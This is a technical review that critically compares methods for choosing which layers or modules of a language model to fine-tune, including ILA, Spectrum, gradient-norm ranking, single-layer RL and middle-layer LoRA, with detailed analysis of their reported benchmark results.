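The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the score $s_i$ into a gate. A gate of 1 keeps the whole change and a gate of 0 restores the starting weights. Ideally each gate would be exactly 0 or 1, with a limit on how many could be 1, but gradient descent needs values that vary smoothly.

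The chain rule shows what moves a score:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_i} = \sigma'(s_i)\,\Big\langle \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta^i},\, \Delta\theta^i \Big\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the results. If applying more of the module's change would lower the loss, the sum is negative and gradient descent raises the module's score. The score barely moves if the change has little effect on the loss. ILA therefore measures how useful a module's change is when all the other modules have changed too.

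Shi and colleagues prove that the exact stopping point matters little once training is stable. One step of gradient descent from the same gates gives nearly the same gate values at two successive training steps, with a difference proportional to $\epsilon$. The proof assumes a smooth loss and bounded weights, and it doesn't establish that the gates identify the right modules.

Learning the gates took only 11 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model. The first step takes longer because ILA has to train every module before it can identify which ones to train. Shi and colleagues found that a quarter to a half of a normal training run was enough for this step. Still, the method saves little unless one ranking can be reused for several datasets.

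### How much the rankings agree

Shi and colleagues ranked modules separately on LIMA, Alpaca-GPT4 and No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 human-written instructions and answers. They counted the top 75 percent as important and compared the resulting sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of modules in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarities ranged from 0.89 to 0.93. Rankings from different random seeds also agreed closely.

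Sets this large overlap a good deal by chance. If two random sets each contain a fraction $p$ of the modules, they share about $p^2$ of all modules and together cover $2p - p^2$. The expected similarity is therefore roughly

$$J_{\mathrm{chance}} = \frac{p^2}{2p-p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}$$

which is 0.60 for $p = 0.75$. It is more revealing to look at the modules left out, since those are the ones that ILA recommends freezing. With 225 modules, each ranking leaves out 56, and the Jaccard similarity determines how many of those 56 two rankings have in common.

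| Rankings compared | Jaccard similarity of the top 75% | Left-out modules in common, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Two random sets | 0.60 | 14 |
| Same model, different instruction data | 0.89–0.93 | 46–50 |
| Same model and data, LoRA or full-weight training | 0.80–0.86 | 37–43 |
| Same model and data, different starting gate scores | 0.78–0.88 | 35–45 |
| After 1% of training and later | 0.69 | 25 |
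| LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B | 0.66–0.75 | 21–32 |

Agreement between datasets is well above chance. The ranking after 1 percent of training is much closer to chance, though agreement between two random sets would rarely exceed 0.65. The modules have hardly changed at that point, so the gates have little to measure.

The figure of 0.60 holds only if every module is equally likely to rank high. If feed-forward matrices, say, ranked high in every model, even rankings from different models would agree more often than that. Mistral-7B has the same arrangement of modules as LLaMA-2-7B, so comparing their rankings can test this. Their average similarity is 0.70, against about 0.90 for one model on different data. Most of the above-chance agreement between one model's rankings is therefore specific to that model.

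The choice of method also affects the ranking. Shi and colleagues started the gate scores at 4, 2 or 1, which correspond to gates of 0.98, 0.88 and 0.73. With the same model and data, the similarity between starting scores of 4 and 1 was only 0.78. Changing this arbitrary setting or training the full weights instead of using LoRA each changed the ranking more than switching datasets did. Shi and colleagues describe ILA as robust to the starting scores, but 21 of the 56 modules it would freeze depend on them.

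### Freezing the lowest-ranked quarter

Shi and colleagues then froze about a quarter of the modules, those with the lowest ranks, and trained the rest from the beginning. They compared the results with those from training every module, both by LoRA and by updating the full weights. The table gives MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Data | Model | LoRA | LoRA with ILA | Full weights | Full weights with ILA |
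|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | LLaMA-2-7B | 3.45 | 3.72 | 3.71 | 3.85 |
| | Mistral-7B | 4.58 | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.77 |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 4.79 | 4.93 | 5.12 | 5.23 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | LLaMA-2-7B | 3.80 | 3.99 | 3.72 | 3.85 |
| | Mistral-7B | 4.89 | 5.02 | 4.78 | 4.91 |
| | Llama 3.1-8B | 5.43 | 5.55 | 5.32 | 5.42 |

Freezing raised the score in all twelve comparisons, by 0.14 points on average. It also raised the scores of the larger LLaMA-2-13B by 0.12 on LIMA and 0.13 on No Robots. These gains are small for MT-Bench, but consistent. The settings also didn't favour ILA, because Shi and colleagues tuned the learning rate and training length for the ordinary methods and reused those values for ILA.

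Freezing a quarter of the modules might help simply because it restricts training, as Pan and colleagues suggested for LISA. If so, it wouldn't matter which quarter was frozen. Shi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning LLaMA-2-7B with LoRA on the No Robots dataset.

| Modules frozen | MMLU | Vicuna questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.58 | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Random, first draw | 44.23 | 5.72 | 3.96 |
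| Random, second draw | 43.98 | 5.62 | 3.89 |
| Nearest the input | 44.02 | 5.58 | 3.71 |
| Nearest the output | 44.61 | 5.65 | 3.99 |
| Lowest-ranked by ILA | 45.78 | 5.90 | 4.15 |

The Vicuna questions are a single-turn conversation test, also graded by GPT-4o. Neither random draw improved on training every module, whereas ILA's choice did on all three tests. This is evidence that ILA's ranking is informative and that training fewer modules doesn't explain the gain by itself. However, it comes from only two draws on one model and one dataset, and Shi and colleagues' main results list different MT-Bench scores for the same runs, both with and without ILA. The random draws also scored within 0.1 points of LoRA on every module, so choosing this many modules at random lowers scores only slightly.

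Shi and colleagues don't report the reverse experiment, freezing the highest-ranked quarter, so the results can't show that the top modules are necessary.

Shi and colleagues tested whether a ranking carries over between datasets by tuning Mistral-7B on LIMA with rankings from three datasets. The model scored 5.38 on MT-Bench with LIMA's own ranking, 5.34 with the one from No Robots and 5.21 with the one from Alpaca-GPT4. It scored highest, 5.44, when they froze only the modules that ranked low on all three datasets. They take this as a reason to combine rankings. But this approach froze fewer modules than any single ranking did, so the lead of 0.06 may come from having more trainable modules.

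### Training only the highest-ranked modules

Training only a few modules and freezing the rest is a more demanding test than freezing a quarter of them. Shi and colleagues ran this test with LoRA, fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the No Robots dataset.

| Modules trained | Number | Vicuna questions | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 225 | 6.25 | 4.68 |
| Top 75% | 169 | 6.42 | 4.87 |
| Top 30% | 68 | 6.27 | 4.75 |
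| Top 20% | 45 | 6.12 | 4.53 |
| Top 10% | 23 | 5.99 | 4.39 |

With the top 30 percent of modules, the model scored slightly higher on MT-Bench than with all of them. Below 30 percent the score fell steadily, and with the top 10 percent it was 0.29 points lower. MMLU stayed between 61.8 and 62.1 throughout. Shi and colleagues describe performance as comparable from 10 to 30 percent of the modules, which fits the upper end of that range better than the lower. The comparison omits the untuned model's score, so the share of the full-tuning gain that was recovered is unknown.

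LLaMA-2-7B behaved similarly with QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores each frozen weight in four bits to save memory. After tuning on LIMA, it scored 2.98 with every module trained, 3.19 with the top 75 percent and 3.01 with the top 30 percent.

The memory saved depends on the training method. Training 30 percent of the modules instead of all of them cut memory use from about 81,000 to 33,000 mebibytes for full-weight training, but only from 33,000 to 29,000 for LoRA, which already has few trainable parameters.

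Shi and colleagues report no results for a random selection of 10, 20 or 30 percent of modules. Without this comparison, their scores show that a small set can be sufficient, but not that ILA's set is better than a random one. This is a serious gap, because Pan and colleagues came close to full tuning in their fixed-layer runs by training two random layers along with the embedding and output matrices.

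The nearest substitute is a test with another model's ranking. Shi and colleagues ranked the modules of LLaMA-2-7B on No Robots and used the result to decide which modules of Mistral-7B to train. With the top 30 percent of this borrowed ranking, Mistral-7B scored 4.60 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.75 for its own ranking. With the top 75 percent, it scored 4.72, compared with 4.87. Its own ranking therefore scored 0.15 points higher in both cases. Reducing the share of trained modules from 30 to 20 percent lowered the score by more, 0.22 points. A random set of modules might do worse than the borrowed ranking, because the two models' rankings overlap somewhat more than they would by chance.

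### Whether the ranking holds when the other modules never train

ILA learns its gates in a model whose modules have all been trained, then uses them to predict what will happen when most modules stay frozen. Because these situations differ, the ranking could overstate or understate a module's importance.

Two modules may both learn to make the model stop after answering. Closing the gate on only one of them then has no effect, because the other still makes the model stop, so both can get low scores. If both are frozen from the start, the model may have no good way to learn the behaviour. Conversely, a module may score high only because the others adapted to its change, and training might have succeeded without it.

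The ILA experiments somewhat limit how serious this problem could be. If redundancy were common among the lowest-ranked modules, freezing 56 of them at once should have hurt performance, but it didn't. However, 169 other modules were free to compensate in those runs. The runs that tuned only 10 to 30 percent of modules left far fewer to compensate, and their scores fell gradually rather than collapsing. These runs were not compared with tuning a random set of the same size, which would show whether the ranking still helps once most modules are frozen.

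### Rankings computed before training

Other methods avoid the problem of learning from a fully trained model by ranking modules or layers before training starts. Hartford, Atkins and colleagues (2024), in *Spectrum*, use only the pretrained weights. They compute each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. Random matrix theory predicts how large these values would be if the entries were pure noise. With $\varepsilon$ as the upper limit of that range, the signal-to-noise ratio is

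$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\sum_{\sigma_k > \varepsilon} \sigma_k}{\sum_{\sigma_k < \varepsilon} \sigma_k}$$

where $\sigma_k$ are the singular values. Hartford and colleagues divide the ratio by the largest singular value and train the top 25 or 50 percent of each type of module, such as the best eight of 32 query matrices. Since the calculation uses no training data, the chosen set is the same for every task.

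Hartford and colleagues tuned selected modules of Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B on a general instruction dataset and reported benchmark scores similar to those from training the whole model. Training only a quarter of the modules in Llama 3 8B cut training time from 103 minutes to 66. They infer that the information critical to post-training lies in a small subset of layers. However, they did not compare their selection with randomly chosen modules, and the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge and reasoning, where a pretrained model already does fairly well.

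In *Aletheia*, Saket (2026) ranks whole layers by gradient norm. The method runs five batches of instruction data through the model, adds up each layer's gradient norms and puts LoRA only in the top half of the layers. Saket applied it to 14 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the ten models timed, training was 16 to 28 percent faster than with LoRA in every layer, and scores on knowledge, mathematics and programming tests mostly stayed close.

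The disadvantage of selective tuning is clearer in the loss on held-out instruction data. Saket gave the selective version 25 percent more steps to use up the time it had saved, but its loss was still higher on all three models compared: 0.368 against 0.311 on Qwen2.5-3B, 0.354 against 0.309 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.716 against 0.648 on Llama-3.1-8B. In most models, the top-ranked half of the layers accounted for more than 80 percent of the total gradient norm, but the other half evidently still contributed something. Saket didn't test a random half of the layers, so the results don't show how much the ranking helped.

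Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, did include such a control on instruction data. They switch off parts of the untrained model and see how much its predictions change. For each input $x$, let $t^*$ be the token that the model considers most likely to come next. The score of layer $l$ is

$$I_l = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\Big(\big|p(t^*\mid x) - p_l^{A}(t^*\mid x)\big| + \big|p(t^*\mid x) - p_l^{M}(t^*\mid x)\big|\Big)$$

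where $D$ is a set of sample inputs, usually 30 of them. In $p_l^A$ the layer's attention output is set to zero, and in $p_l^M$ its feed-forward output. The score measures how much the pretrained model relies on a layer, which isn't necessarily how much a change to that layer would help. Zuo and colleagues found that these scores correlated fairly well, at 0.63 to 0.89, with the layers' contributions after LoRA training.

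They then trained LoRA in selected layers of a 36-layer model on Chinese instructions and measured perplexity, which is calculated from the next-token loss and is better when lower. The 12 highest-scoring layers gave a perplexity 4.10 (25.0 percent) lower than 12 random layers, which implies values of about 12.3 and 16.4. The 12 layers nearest the input gave about 14.0, and the 12 nearest the output about 15.0. So the ranking worked better than choosing layers at random or simply by depth.

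But training all 36 layers gave a perplexity of 5.75, less than half that of the best 12. Training the best 12 instead of random layers closed only about two-fifths of the gap to training the whole network, and the ranking's advantage over random choice was largest at 12 layers. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts reference answers, not how good its own answers are, so this result doesn't directly contradict the small losses that Shi and colleagues saw on MT-Bench.

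Evidence from other kinds of training is mixed. *Where to Adapt Matters* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that choosing layers by how much they alter the hidden state worked better on mathematics and programming than choosing the same number at random. On a scheduling task in *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026), eight layers chosen from the model's internal activity gave 39.8 percent accuracy and eight random layers gave 40.7 percent, a difference within the noise.

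Every test of the rankings on instruction data used SFT, so it is still unknown whether the same modules would matter most under DPO or reinforcement learning from human preferences.

### Whether the important set depends on the data

Zuo and colleagues disagree with Shi and colleagues about how well one ranking of layers works across datasets. They trained LoRA in the 24-layer Qwen2.5-0.5B on four instruction datasets, which covered Chinese instructions, English instructions, programming, and general requests written by people. For each dataset, they selected the seven layers that contributed most to the trained model's predictions. The average Jaccard similarity between these sets was 0.395, and they conclude that no fixed set of layers can be best for every task.

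The contrast with ILA's 0.90 is partly an effect of set size. For seven layers out of 24, the chance formula gives 0.17, not 0.60. Two of these sets typically shared four of their seven layers, where chance would give two. To put both results on one scale, one can ask how far each similarity lies along the way from chance to perfect agreement:

$$\frac{0.90-0.60}{1-0.60} = 0.75, \qquad \frac{0.395-0.17}{1-0.17} = 0.27$$

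The gap narrows but doesn't disappear.

Some of the remaining variation may be measurement noise. When Zuo and colleagues repeated their ranking of untrained models on new sets of 30 inputs from the same data, the selections had an average similarity of only 0.65 to 0.75, depending on the model. Their datasets also differ more from one another than Shi and colleagues' do. The three layers nearest the input appeared in all four selections, while the programming data added layers from the middle of the network and the Chinese instructions added some near the output. Tian and colleagues also found that results depended on the task in TinyLlama, where one layer near the output had large gradients for commonsense questions but was less prominent for arithmetic.

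Shi and colleagues compared LIMA, No Robots and Alpaca-GPT4, which all consist of general instructions. They also ranked the modules of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two sets of worked solutions to reasoning problems and found a similarity of 0.86, again between datasets of the same kind. They didn't compare an instruction dataset with a reasoning dataset on one model. Their results support a stable set of modules for general instruction tuning, but they don't show that the set stays the same for everything a model learns after pretraining.

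## The view that the middle layers suffice

Shi and colleagues have to train a model once before they can rank its modules. That step would be unnecessary if a layer's depth alone indicated how useful it is to train. Two studies from 2026 suggest that it does, and that the useful layers are in the middle. Zhang and colleagues trained single layers with RL, and the best ones lay near the middle of every model they tried. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) used SFT, adding LoRA to one stretch of the network at a time, and got their best scores from stretches between the two ends.

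### Training one layer at a time with RL

Zhang and colleagues define a layer's contribution as its recovered share when they train that layer alone with RL. They freeze everything else, including the embedding and output matrices. Their test is therefore stricter than Pan and colleagues' fixed-layer runs, which always trained both matrices along with the two chosen layers.

All layers in a model have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain why one layer does better than another. In Qwen3-1.7B, one of the smaller models in the study, each layer has about 50 million parameters, or 3 percent of the total.

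The seven models come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. One is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that the company DeepSeek had already trained on worked solutions from a larger system. The three RL algorithms are closely related. In GRPO, which compares answers to the same problem, an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

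Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are correct and correct answers earn a reward of 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the same answers get 0.75 and −0.25. It also leaves out a correction for answer length. GiGPO, which is for tasks with many steps, also compares the actions that different attempts took from the same situation.

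The training tasks covered mathematics, programming and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. 网易's *单层RL超越全参数训练，跨任务跨模型跨算法全部验证* (2026), a Chinese-language news report on the study, describes the tests in detail. After training on mathematics, the Qwen3 models were tested on twelve benchmarks in four categories (mathematics, programming, reasoning and language), each worth a quarter of the overall score. IFEval, which measures instruction following, is one of three language benchmarks, so it makes up a twelfth of the total. The training did not directly reward instruction following.

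### The best and worst single layers

The clearest example is Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a pretrained model that had not undergone SFT. 网易 reports the model's average scores on four mathematics benchmarks after GRPO training.

| Part trained | Average score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.1 | 0 |
| Layer 24, the weakest | 46.1 | 0.28 |
| Every layer | 50.8 | 1 |
| Layer 10, the strongest | 51.8 | 1.14 |

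The shares differ slightly from the 0.30 and 1.15 that the rounded scores give. Layer 10 gained almost four times as much as layer 24. The model has 28 layers, so layer 10 is a little over a third of the way up and layer 24 is close to the top. Across all seven models, the layers that contributed most were between 40 and 60 percent of the way up, and those near either end contributed much less. The best layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base is therefore slightly below that range.

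The 5.7-point gap between the two layers is much more certain than layer 10's one-point lead over full tuning. The four benchmarks include problems from the AMC, an American school competition, and AMC test sets are small. If the set had 40 problems, one extra correct answer would raise the four-benchmark average by about 0.6 points. Layer 10's score was also the highest of 28, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If six equally good layers each had a random error of half a point, the best score would on average be about 0.6 points above that layer's true level. So layer 10 probably matches full tuning, but the evidence that it does better is weak.

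Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains from RL are concentrated in a small number of layers. The scores support this only in a limited sense. Even the weakest layer of Qwen3-1.7B-Base recovered 0.28 of the gain by itself, so the contributions of all 28 layers add up to at least

$$28 \times 0.28 \approx 7.8$$

times the gain from full tuning. If each layer supplied a separate part of the improvement, the contributions would add up to about 1. Instead, many layers must be able to produce much of the same improvement. A high contribution shows how much a layer can achieve when it has to do all the learning. It doesn't show how much of the work the layer does when all the others are training too.

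### The learning rate

The choice of learning rate could have biased the comparison. Zhang and colleagues first searched for the best rate for full tuning, then used it for every single-layer run. NetEase reports that all runs also used the same batch size, number of passes through the data and penalty for drifting from the starting model, and continued until they stopped improving.

This procedure probably favours full tuning. Pan and colleagues' best learning rate for LISA was ten times their best rate for full tuning, so a single layer might also do better with a higher rate. If so, the shares are underestimates, and the evidence that one layer can match full tuning is stronger. The low scores are harder to interpret. Tuning layer 24 may help less than tuning layer 10, or layer 24 may need a different rate. The second explanation is less likely because changing the learning rate in a separate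 test didn't alter the ranking of the layers.

### How stable the ranking is

Zhang and colleagues report that the layer rankings were strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, RL algorithms and model families. The correlation across model families matters most for the claim that the middle layers suffice. Shi and colleagues found that rankings for one model agreed well across datasets, but rankings for different models agreed much less, which suggests that each model needs its own ranking. If the RL result holds generally, someone with a new model could skip the ranking and start with a layer about halfway up.

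However, all seven models come from one developer, and the two Qwen families have similar designs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between, say, Qwen and Llama would be.

The layers' roles may already be fixed when RL begins. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) disabled layers in pretrained models and in versions of the same models that had been through instruction tuning, distillation from a stronger model, or RL, then measured the effect on mathematical problem-solving. The layers that mattered most were the same before and after post-training. If pretraining determines which layers a model uses for mathematics, the same layers should remain useful for RL on different sets of problems.

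This explanation is incomplete because Nepal and colleagues tested which layers a model needs, while a layer's contribution measures how much the model gains when that layer changes. A layer could be indispensable and still have little room for improvement. The explanation also concerns mathematics, so it doesn't show why the same ranking should appear in household tasks.

### What the RL result implies for alignment tuning

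The RL study applies to preference tuning only by analogy. In mathematics, programming and ALFWorld, software can check whether the model succeeded. In preference tuning, the reward depends on people's judgments of an answer, including its tone, level of detail and whether refusing was appropriate. These qualities depend partly on wording, which layers near the output may influence more than they influence the steps of a calculation.

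The starting point also differs. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 44.1 on mathematics before any RL, so training mostly made an existing ability more reliable. Some of such a gain can come from simple habits, such as stating the final answer in the expected format or finishing before the length limit. Training one layer may be enough to instil these habits, even if it couldn't make a text predictor hold a conversation. The closest evidence on preference tuning itself comes from Chen and colleagues, who used DPO to train groups of adjacent layers.

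### Other experiments with single layers

Two other 2026 studies also found that single layers differ greatly in how well they train, but attribute the differences to something other than depth.

In *Label-free steering* (2026), researchers used RL without answer labels to train only biases, which are numbers added to a layer's internal values. They compared nine layers spread from the bottom to the top of one model, with exactly 3,584 trainable biases in each. Before comparing the results, they measured how much of the model's gradient fell on each layer's biases:

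$$E_l = \|P_l\, g\|^2$$

Here $g$ is the gradient for a fixed batch of 16 problems, and $P_l$ keeps only the part that belongs to layer $l$. Layers with a larger $E_l$ tended to reach higher accuracy, with a Spearman correlation of 0.917. Across the nine layers, a layer's rank by $E_l$ typically differed from its rank by accuracy by about one place.

The experiment confirms that training equal numbers of parameters in different layers doesn't produce equal gains. It also suggests that a layer may be good to train when the loss is sensitive to changes in it. If middle layers usually have the most useful gradients, choosing layers by depth would usually work, but measuring the gradients would be more reliable when a model departs from the pattern. In SFT, however, Tian and colleagues found that choosing layers by gradients measured only at the start of training was no better on average than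 choosing them at random.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied zeroth-order tuning, which needs no backward pass. It shifts the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $z$, then the same distance the other way, and estimates the gradient from the difference in loss:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta + \mu z) - \mathcal{L}(\theta - \mu z)}{2\mu}\, z$$

In one study, training a single dominant layer matched or beat zeroth-order tuning of the whole model. The dominant layer was the same across tasks but differed between models. These results fit the view that each model has its own important layers better than they fit a general rule that the middle layers suffice.

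Tuning the whole model is at a disadvantage in the zeroth-order result, though, because the estimate $\hat{g}$ becomes noisier as more weights shift at once. Shifting only one layer removes most of that noise, which may be part of why a single layer can match the whole model. The noise can't explain why one particular layer dominates, since all the layers are about the same size.

### Training one fifth of the network at a time

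Zhao and colleagues tested how the depth of the trained layers affects SFT in OLMo2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, using sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. They divided each model's layers into five equal segments and added LoRA only to chosen segments. They write each choice as a five-digit code, starting with the segment nearest the input, so 01000 means that only the second segment is trained, and 11111 is ordinary LoRA in every layer. They call the method Mid-Block Efficient Tuning when the chosen segments are in the middle.

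The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | LoRA in every layer | Best middle setting | A segment at one end |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 0.19 | not stated | 0.135 (00001) |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | 0.375 (01000) | not stated |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | 0.30 (01110) | 0.22 (10000) |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | 0.32 (01100) | 0.25 (10000) |

The most striking result was for the 7-billion-parameter model, where training six or seven of the 32 layers gave a score of 0.375, compared with 0.28 for training all of them. Segments at either end did worse than ordinary LoRA wherever the table reports their scores.

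The leads on the two larger models are much smaller. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems. If Zhao and colleagues used all of them, the difference between two independent scores near 0.3 has a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{1319} + \frac{0.27 \times 0.73}{1319}} \approx 0.018$$

The lead of 0.03 on OLMo2-13B is less than two standard errors, and so is the lead on OLMo2-32B. Each is also the best result from several settings, so chance may account for part of it. The lead of 0.095 on OLMo2-7B is about five standard errors, which is too large for the choice of test problems to explain. Training with different random seeds would add further variation, but the scores don't show how much.

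Ordinary LoRA's scores also barely changed with model size, at 0.28, 0.27 and 0.29 for models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models in the same family are normally better at arithmetic, so something in the training or scoring probably held all three back, possibly the answer format, a limit on answer length or a poor learning rate. Training only the middle layers may have helped because it avoided this problem, in which case its advantage might shrink where ordinary LoRA works well.

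The comparison also omits the untuned models' scores, so readers cannot calculate what share of the gain each setting recovered. A setting that beats ordinary LoRA might have recovered more of the gain or done less damage to a model that could already solve the problems.

### Where the best segment lies

The segment that did best in OLMo2-7B covers 20 to 40 percent of the depth, in the lower middle of the stack. Zhao and colleagues call it "upper-middle", although they also describe 10000 as the bottom segment and 00001 as the top one, next to the output. In a later comparison they label 10000 "top-layer" and 00001 "tail-layer". "Top" there seems to mean the start of the stack, as in a diagram with the input at the top.

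The discussion of the GSM8K results makes clear that the digits run from input to output, since it explains the poor score of 00001 by saying that changing only the output mapping isn't enough. On that reading, 01000 covers 20 to 40 percent of the depth, rather than the 60 to 80 percent it would cover in the reverse order, so the 7-billion-parameter model favours the layers just below the centre. The best setting for OLMo2-32B, 01100, covers 20 to 60 percent and also leans towards the input.

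### How many parameters each setting trained

Zhao and colleagues are inconsistent about how many parameters each setting trains. They write that they kept the number "nearly constant" across segments, but also that 01100 used fewer than ordinary LoRA. They list LoRA ranks of 8 and 64. The number of parameters that LoRA trains is proportional to the number of layers times the rank, so the possible ratios can be calculated.

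| Segments trained | Same rank as ordinary LoRA | Rank 64, against rank 8 in every layer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2 times as many | 1.6 times as many |
| Two | 0.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Three | 0.6 times | 4.8 times |

With these ranks, no setting trains close to the same number of parameters as ordinary LoRA. The number could be "nearly constant" across single segments, which are all about the same size, but not in the main result, where one segment beat the whole network.

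The comparisons with the ends have a similar problem. On OLMo2-13B, the score of 0.30 comes from training three segments and the score of 0.22 from training one, so the difference of 0.08 reflects both where the trained layers are and how many there are. A fairer test would compare 00100 with 10000 and 00001 at the same rank. Chen and colleagues' DPO experiments include a matched budget of this kind.

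### Scores by tenths of depth

A second experiment avoids this difficulty by comparing only segments of equal size. Zhao and colleagues divided the 40 layers of OLMo2-13B into ten segments of four layers and trained one segment at a time. They measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups.

| Depth of the trained segment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.4503 |
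| 10–20% | 0.4589 |
| 20–30% | 0.4693 |
| 30–40% | 0.4761 |
| 40–50% | 0.4771 |
| 50–60% | 0.4754 |
| 60–70% | 0.4502 |
| 70–80% | 0.4215 |
| 80–90% | 0.3966 |
| 90–100% | 0.3821 |

The scores rise gently from the input to a peak just below the centre of the network, then fall steeply towards the output. They support a stable region from 20 to 60 percent of the depth, narrower than the 20 to 80 percent that Zhao and colleagues infer. The four segments between 20 and 60 percent scored within 0.008 of one another. The segment from 60 to 70 percent did no better than the bottom tenth of the network, and the segment from 70 to 80 percent did clearly worse.

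The same experiment with three segments gave 0.4650 for the bottom third, 0.4721 for the middle and 0.4550 for the top. The top third scored higher than any of the four tenths it overlaps. Training about thirteen layers there evidently made up for much of the shortfall from training only four, so the number of trained layers matters as well as their depth. In the middle, however, training the best four layers gave a slightly higher score than training the whole third.

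The meaning of the scores is less clear. ToxiGen's statements are about evenly split between toxic and harmless, so guessing would get about half of them right. If accuracy here means telling the two apart, all thirteen scores are worse than guessing, and training the middle layers led to fewer errors but didn't produce a model that could do the task. A comparison with the untuned model and with ordinary LoRA would show whether training any segment improved on the starting point.

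Neither GSM8K nor ToxiGen measures instruction following, although Zhao and colleagues present their work as a study of how that ability arises. The tuning results therefore don't show that training the middle layers can turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

### Why the middle might absorb new behaviour

Zhao and colleagues propose that SFT integrates new information with what the model already knows in the middle layers, but changes the top layers more aggressively and overwrites older features there. If so, training only the middle layers should teach the task with less damage to existing features.

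Their evidence begins with a comparison of pretrained models and the developers' own SFT versions. For each layer, they recorded the hidden states that a set of texts produced in both models and compared the two with centred kernel alignment (CKA):

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde{K}_b, \tilde{K}_s\rangle}{\|\tilde{K}_b\|\,\|\tilde{K}_s\|}$$

The matrix $\tilde{K}_b$ records the similarity between each pair of texts' states in the pretrained model, after subtracting the average, and $\tilde{K}_s$ does the same for the SFT model. A CKA of 1 means that both models arrange the texts in the same way. In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to 0.94. The distance between the models' average states was also small for most of the network and rose sharply in the last few layers.

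These measurements show where the two models' states differ, but the training changes that caused the difference may be in earlier layers. Each layer adds to a running state, so small changes lower down can accumulate and become visible only near the top. In both versions of the models, the states spread over many directions in the middle layers and then collapsed into a few in the last fifth of the network. This narrowing is present before SFT, and it could make an existing difference more prominent.

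The weights give more direct evidence. Zhao and colleagues tuned the models themselves and calculated how far each layer's attention matrices had moved:

$$\Delta \mathcal{W}^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \|W_s - W_b\|_F^2}$$

The sum runs over the layer's four attention matrices, and $W_b$ and $W_s$ are the weights before and after tuning. In OLMo2-13B, the change was about 0.05 near the input, began to climb after the midpoint and exceeded 0.10 in the last layer. The top layers therefore did change more than those near the input, by a factor of about two. However, the calculation leaves out the feed-forward matrices, which hold about two-thirds of a layer's weights in a model such as LLaMA-2-7B.

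Zhao and colleagues suggest that the training signal is strongest next to the output and weakens toward the lower layers. But a large change in the top layers could be useful or could be overwriting something, and its size doesn't show which.

They also tried to predict the next token directly from the state after each layer. In OLMo2-32B, this almost never worked for the first 50 layers. Accuracy on MMLU then rose from near zero to more than 0.60 within the last 14 layers, before falling to 0.52 at the end. The top layers thus convert the state into a form that the output matrix can map to the next token. This may explain why training only the top layers did little for arithmetic, since the model has done most of its processing by then, but the result doesn't show that SFT stores new abilities in the middle layers.

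To test cause and effect, Zhao and colleagues swapped blocks of layers between pretrained and SFT models. In one test with OLMo2-13B, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered the MMLU score by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. The standard error of a single score is around 0.004, even using all of MMLU's about 14,000 questions. Two scores on the same questions can be compared more precisely than this suggests, but differences so small are still weak support for the theory. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the effects are marginal and rely on similar patterns across datasets and models.

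They also found that a model with LoRA only in the middle layers predicted text almost the same way as the untuned model, which fits the idea that such training preserves earlier knowledge. The most direct test of whether tuning overwrites that knowledge would be to train everything except the top fifth of the layers (11110). If changes at the top are harmful, this setup should clearly outperform ordinary LoRA, and also freezing the bottom fifth should add little.

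### How wide the middle is

The two studies agree that the ends are poor places to train, but they give the middle different boundaries.

| Study | Model and task | Best layers | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, mathematics | Layer 10 of 28 | just over a third |
| | Seven models, RL tasks | Highest contributions | 40–60% |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo2-7B, GSM8K | 01000 | 20–40% |
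| | OLMo2-32B, GSM8K | 01100 | 20–60% |
| | OLMo2-13B, GSM8K | 01110 | 20–80% |
| | OLMo2-13B, ToxiGen | Fifth tenth | 40–50% |

A range of 20 to 80 percent covers three-fifths of the network, or about 19 layers of a 32-layer model, so a developer who follows it is mostly just avoiding the ends. The RL result is more precise about depth than the SFT results and better controlled, since it compares every layer separately and with the same number of parameters. However, the SFT results come from a method closer to alignment tuning.

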